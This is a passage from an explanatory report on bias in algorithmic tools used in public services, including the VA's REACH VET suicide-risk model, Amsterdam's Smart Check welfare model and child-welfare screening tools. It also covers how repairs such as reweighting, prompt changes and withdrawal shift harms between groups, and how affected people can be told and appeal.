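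The laboratory's summary reports equitable performance but gives no figures for women. Dent and colleagues' evaluation doesn't show how the new model performs for them, because it covers patients flagged up to June 2021, under the old model. It found no significant link between the programme and deaths by suicide. Over 12 months, the hazard ratio (which compares death rates, with 1 meaning no difference) was 1.25, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.67. The study would have needed about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference. An earlier evaluation did link the programme to fewer recorded suicide attempts. Dent and colleagues suggest that the programme may work less well for men or for people who use more lethal methods. If so, the patients at highest risk of death are not necessarily those it would help most.

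Because the VA scores its patients every month, a woman the old model missed can appear on the new list if she is still at high risk. Neither the officials' testimony nor the press coverage mentions any attempt to find women missed between 2017 and 2025. Evan Carey, a VA official, told Congress that veterans' care doesn't depend only on a flag, since the department also screens them regularly, according to Government Executive's *AI-based suicide prevention efforts at VA always have human involvement, official says* (2025). Screening limits the harm but doesn't replace the extra contact flagged patients receive. Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026) lists the programme as still in use.

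### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam checked its welfare model for bias before staff relied on it. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, which would screen welfare applications and flag those that investigators should examine. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants at home, so a wrong flag harms the applicant. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors.

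The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, age and nationality. It learned from 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city gave journalists its code and ran tests for them on data that it couldn't legally share. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the results, including these for the original model:

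| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last shows the opposite. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups.

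Experts tested the model on recent applications by re-examining those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

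The city then reweighted the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. In a simplified example, investigators had labelled 40 of 100 past cases involving Western applicants as worth investigating, and 60 of 100 involving non-Western applicants.

| | Western | Non-Western |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating | 40 cases × 1.25 = 50 | 60 cases × 0.83 = 50 |
| Not worth investigating | 60 cases × 0.83 = 50 | 40 cases × 1.25 = 50 |

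After weighting, half of each group counts as worth investigating, so using facts that merely stand in for nationality doesn't improve the model's predictions. This is sensible if the original difference came from prejudiced investigators, but if the difference was real, the weights discard accurate information.

The repair corrected the disparity by nationality on old applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city then used the model on all incoming applications in a pilot from June to August 2023.

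| Comparison | First model, old applications | Reweighted model, old applications | Reweighted model, live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged more often | About equal | Dutch applicants wrongly flagged more often |
| Sex | Men wrongly flagged more often | Gap remained | Women 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged |

The number of investigations increased, but each was about as likely to find a problem as before. In late November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the project.

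The extra investigations probably happened because more than half the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers had normally flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose a model catches 60% of applications with errors and wrongly flags 30% of the rest. If 500 of 1,000 applications have errors, it makes 300 correct flags and 150 wrong ones. If only 70 have errors, it makes 42 correct flags and 279 wrong ones. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have solved this easily, but can't explain why the bias changed direction. The pilot was short, so part of the reversal may be chance. The model had also completely replaced the caseworkers, so the city couldn't compare their results. It could have done so by randomly assigning half the applications to caseworkers, as researchers did with risk scores in Larimer.

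The people most affected had opposed the project from early on. The city's Participation Council, a 15-member body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded officials to drop age and some other variables. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city carried on. During the pilot, according to Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee checked each flag, a second investigated if necessary, and a third made the decision. The first check could spare a wrongly flagged applicant a full investigation. The published accounts don't mention any later contact with applicants who were investigated needlessly.

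### Withdrawal in Oregon and replacement in Los Angeles

Oregon introduced a child-welfare screening tool in 2018, inspired by Allegheny's. In April 2022, the Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* publicised Cheng and colleagues' finding that using Allegheny's tool alone would have led to Black children being investigated much more often than white children. Soon afterwards, Oregon announced that its hotline workers would stop using its own tool, to reduce disparities in which families were investigated. It moved to a structured set of questions that guides the worker's decision.

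Oregon's decision to stop using its tool was a reasonable precaution, but it doesn't guarantee a smaller racial gap in investigations. The evidence from Allegheny is mixed. An unpublished analysis by the developers of Allegheny's tool, which the Associated Press reported in 2022, found that the tool had no significant effect on the gap, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues later found that the gap had narrowed. Oregon would need its own before-and-after comparison to know whether families are better off. Oregon hadn't shared scores with families, so parents couldn't tell whether a high score had contributed to an investigation. Illinois had already dropped its tool, and California had abandoned a proposed one after spending $195,273 on developing the idea.

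The Los Angeles region's homelessness authority used a points-based questionnaire on matters such as illness, drug use and violence to decide who should have priority for supportive housing. People with low scores were less likely to get priority. In 2023, journalists analysed several years of scores and found that Black and Latino people tended to receive lower scores than white people.

People who have reason to distrust officials may not tell a stranger about drugs or abuse, so the questionnaire could partly measure willingness to disclose instead of need. More data from the same questions wouldn't fix that. The authority worked with university researchers on a replacement that included changes to the questions. A better questionnaire only helps people who answer it, so anyone still waiting because of an old score needs a new assessment.

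### Continued use in New York

New York City's Administration for Children's Services, which investigates child abuse and neglect, has kept its system despite racial differences in the results. It started in 2018 with one score meant to identify children at high risk of severe harm and now has six algorithms, according to Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026), an article strongly critical of the agency. The original model was trained on cases from 2013 and 2014 in which a child was severely harmed. Its 279 variables include the mother's age, the family's neighbourhood, and whether a parent was abused as a child.

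The agency's own audit "found substantial variation across race/ethnic groups", which the agency attributes partly to genuine differences between the groups and partly to implicit and systemic factors. It also argues that the algorithms don't need public oversight because they only set the order in which staff review cases, and people make the final decisions.

The defence has some merit. Severe harm is closer to what the agency wants to prevent than removal is, and removal is what Allegheny's tool predicts. A second look at a case can also protect a family from a careless decision. But real differences between groups would justify unequal scores only if children with the same score came to harm equally often, and the agency would need to publish that comparison. Choosing whom to review is itself a decision if it exposes some families to more scrutiny than others.

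New York's model counts earlier contact with the agency even when it led to no finding of abuse or neglect, so a mistaken investigation can make another more likely. This variable looks especially hard to defend, and the city could retrain the model without it to see how much accuracy is lost. When auditors retrained Allegheny's model without juvenile probation records, the loss was negligible. In its yearly disclosures, New York doesn't explain in detail what data the algorithms were trained on or how caseworkers use them, so a family can't work out whether a score affected its case.

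### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a different outcome | The label is a poor stand-in for need | Strong for the care-management score that predicted cost |
| Add cases or variables | Too few examples, or missing facts that matter to one group | An official summary reports equitable performance for REACH VET 2.0 |
| Reweight the data | Past labels are biased against a group | Worked on old applications in Amsterdam, then reversed in the pilot |
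| Change the threshold | Too many flags, or unequal errors at one cut-off | The effect on error counts is predictable, but the effect on clients is less certain |
| Change the prompt | An LLM responds to identity when it shouldn't | Reduced stereotyping in chatbot replies, but weak evidence for diagnosis |
| Switch models | The fault is specific to one model | Several audits found large differences between models |
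| Restrict use | The tool is unreliable for certain groups or tasks | Little direct evidence |
| Human review | Mistakes in single cases | Allegheny's screeners offset much of the tool's racial gap, but reviewers easily miss a slight bias |
| Withdraw the tool | No adequate repair exists | Ends the tool's influence, with results that depend on what replaces it |

Changing the outcome a model predicts is the best-supported response, mainly because of the results for the care-management score. In a newer example, *Predicting firearm suicide among US Army veterans transitioning from active service* (2026) compared a model that predicts suicide by any method with one that predicts only firearm suicide. The firearm model was fairer by sex and race at every threshold. At the strictest threshold, though, the general model was better at predicting firearm suicides, so a service with very few places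 would have to give up some accuracy to use the fairer model.

A provider can also retrain a model for a single group. *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* takes this approach with veterans involved in the criminal legal system. Their annual suicide rate is about 150 per 100,000, compared with about 40 for other VA patients. Retraining suits a group whose risk factors differ from everyone else's, if the group has enough recorded outcomes to train the model.

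Changing the prompt is the easiest way to try to reduce disparities in an LLM's outputs, but also the easiest to overrate. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026) tested three prompts on 286 published diagnostic puzzles. The study assigned each patient one of four races and one of two sexes, then asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for a diagnosis. The first prompt asked for the most likely diagnosis, the second told the model to repeat the process ten times and reconcile the answers, and the third told it to think step by step. The basic prompt produced ten significant differences in accuracy by race or sex, the repeated version four, and the step-by-step version none.

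The researchers conclude that step-by-step prompting may reduce bias. But they made 216 comparisons by race and 72 by sex without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 14 significant results, and they found 14, so there may have been no bias to reduce. The uneven split between prompts is harder to explain by chance, but the comparisons overlap, so one odd result can count more than once. For instance, with the basic prompt and images, GPT-5's slightly lower accuracy for Black women produced two of the ten differences, one compared with White women and one compared with Hispanic women.

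Accuracy depended much more on the model than on the prompt. Given written descriptions of the images, GPT-5 was correct about 81% of the time and the other two models about 55%, regardless of the patient or prompt. A service that switches models still has to repeat its fairness tests, because the new model may have a different fault. Changing the prompt can also make disparities worse. In the housing audit, adding one instruction greatly widened the largest gap between groups, though the sample was tiny.

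Restricting the use of an AI tool can protect clients, but it can also deny them a benefit. If a council finds that its AI scribe misunderstands people with speech impairments, social workers could take notes by hand for those clients. The clients would get more accurate records but less of the worker's attention during the conversation. For more serious decisions, the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) urges states to decide whether to use AI at all before planning how. Amsterdam's Participation Council objected on similar grounds, and its members would probably not have accepted any amount of reweighting.

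### How a repair moves harm between groups

When places are limited, adding people from one group displaces others. REACH VET flags about 6,700 veterans a month, so if version 2.0 adds 300 women to the list, 300 other veterans drop off. This is an improvement if the women are at greater risk or would benefit more, but the VA would need to follow both groups to find out. If it can't accept the loss to the veterans who drop off, it has to pay for more places.

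Correcting a tool for one characteristic can also shift errors onto people who share another. When Amsterdam reweighted its data by nationality alone, the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened. This may be because the model had relied on some facts common among immigrants and others common among parents, and relied more on the second kind when the new weights made the first less useful. Weighting by nationality and parenthood together might have prevented this, but each added characteristic divides the data into smaller groups with less reliable results.

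A repair can narrow the gap between two groups on one measure and widen it on another. In Amsterdam, the reweighting narrowed the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in how often they were wrongly flagged, but widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. After a repair, an organisation should therefore recalculate the results for every group, including those it wasn't trying to help, and test again on live cases.

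### Telling clients, reopening decisions and hearing appeals

Reports of these repairs mostly cover the tool and rarely the people it had already affected. Clients often don't know that a tool was used in their case. A veteran flagged by REACH VET should find out, because the clinician who calls is supposed to explain that the VA has identified an elevated risk of suicide. A veteran whom the model misses gets no call and so doesn't know to complain.

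Child-welfare agencies disagree about whether to tell families their scores. In 2022, Allegheny and Oregon didn't share them, Douglas County said it would on request, and Larimer planned to share them if it adopted its tool. Thad Paul, a manager in Larimer, told the Associated Press, "It's their life and their history." Erin Dalton, who runs Allegheny's human services department, worried that parents who saw their scores might avoid services they needed. Her concern is fair because past use of public mental health care can raise a score. But secrecy may also deter parents. Robin Frank, a lawyer for parents in Pittsburgh, said some clients had already asked whether the system was watching them because they used public assistance, and she couldn't answer.

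People who aren't told about an error can't ask for a past decision to be reopened. Allegheny's tool showed workers wrong scores for some referrals before the county fixed the fault, and the affected families had no way to find out. Wrong decisions can affect a very large number of people. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which involved a risk-profiling algorithm, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years.

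An organisation can reopen decisions only if it has kept the old inputs, scores and outcomes. It could then run the corrected tool on past cases and have staff review those where the result changes. Cases with continuing effects, such as those of a person still waiting for housing or a child still in foster care, should come first. Amsterdam would have had an easier job because its investigators had already recorded which flags in the pilot were wrong.

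Public information about a tool can also go out of date. Amsterdam's entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as no longer in use. But it still describes the model as fairer than the existing process and better than staff at choosing whom to investigate, and omits the pilot results that contradict both claims. An applicant wrongly flagged in 2023 could read the entry and conclude the tool had worked.

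An appeal procedure helps only if it covers the harm that occurred. Air Force Times reports that the VA's inventory of AI systems tracks whether high-impact ones have appeal procedures. But people usually appeal against a decision, and a welfare applicant who was wrongly investigated and then approved has no adverse decision to challenge. Neither do parents whose investigation ends without a finding. To help them, an appeal procedure would have to allow complaints about the investigation itself and give them access to the score and the records behind it, so that they could correct errors before the next referral.
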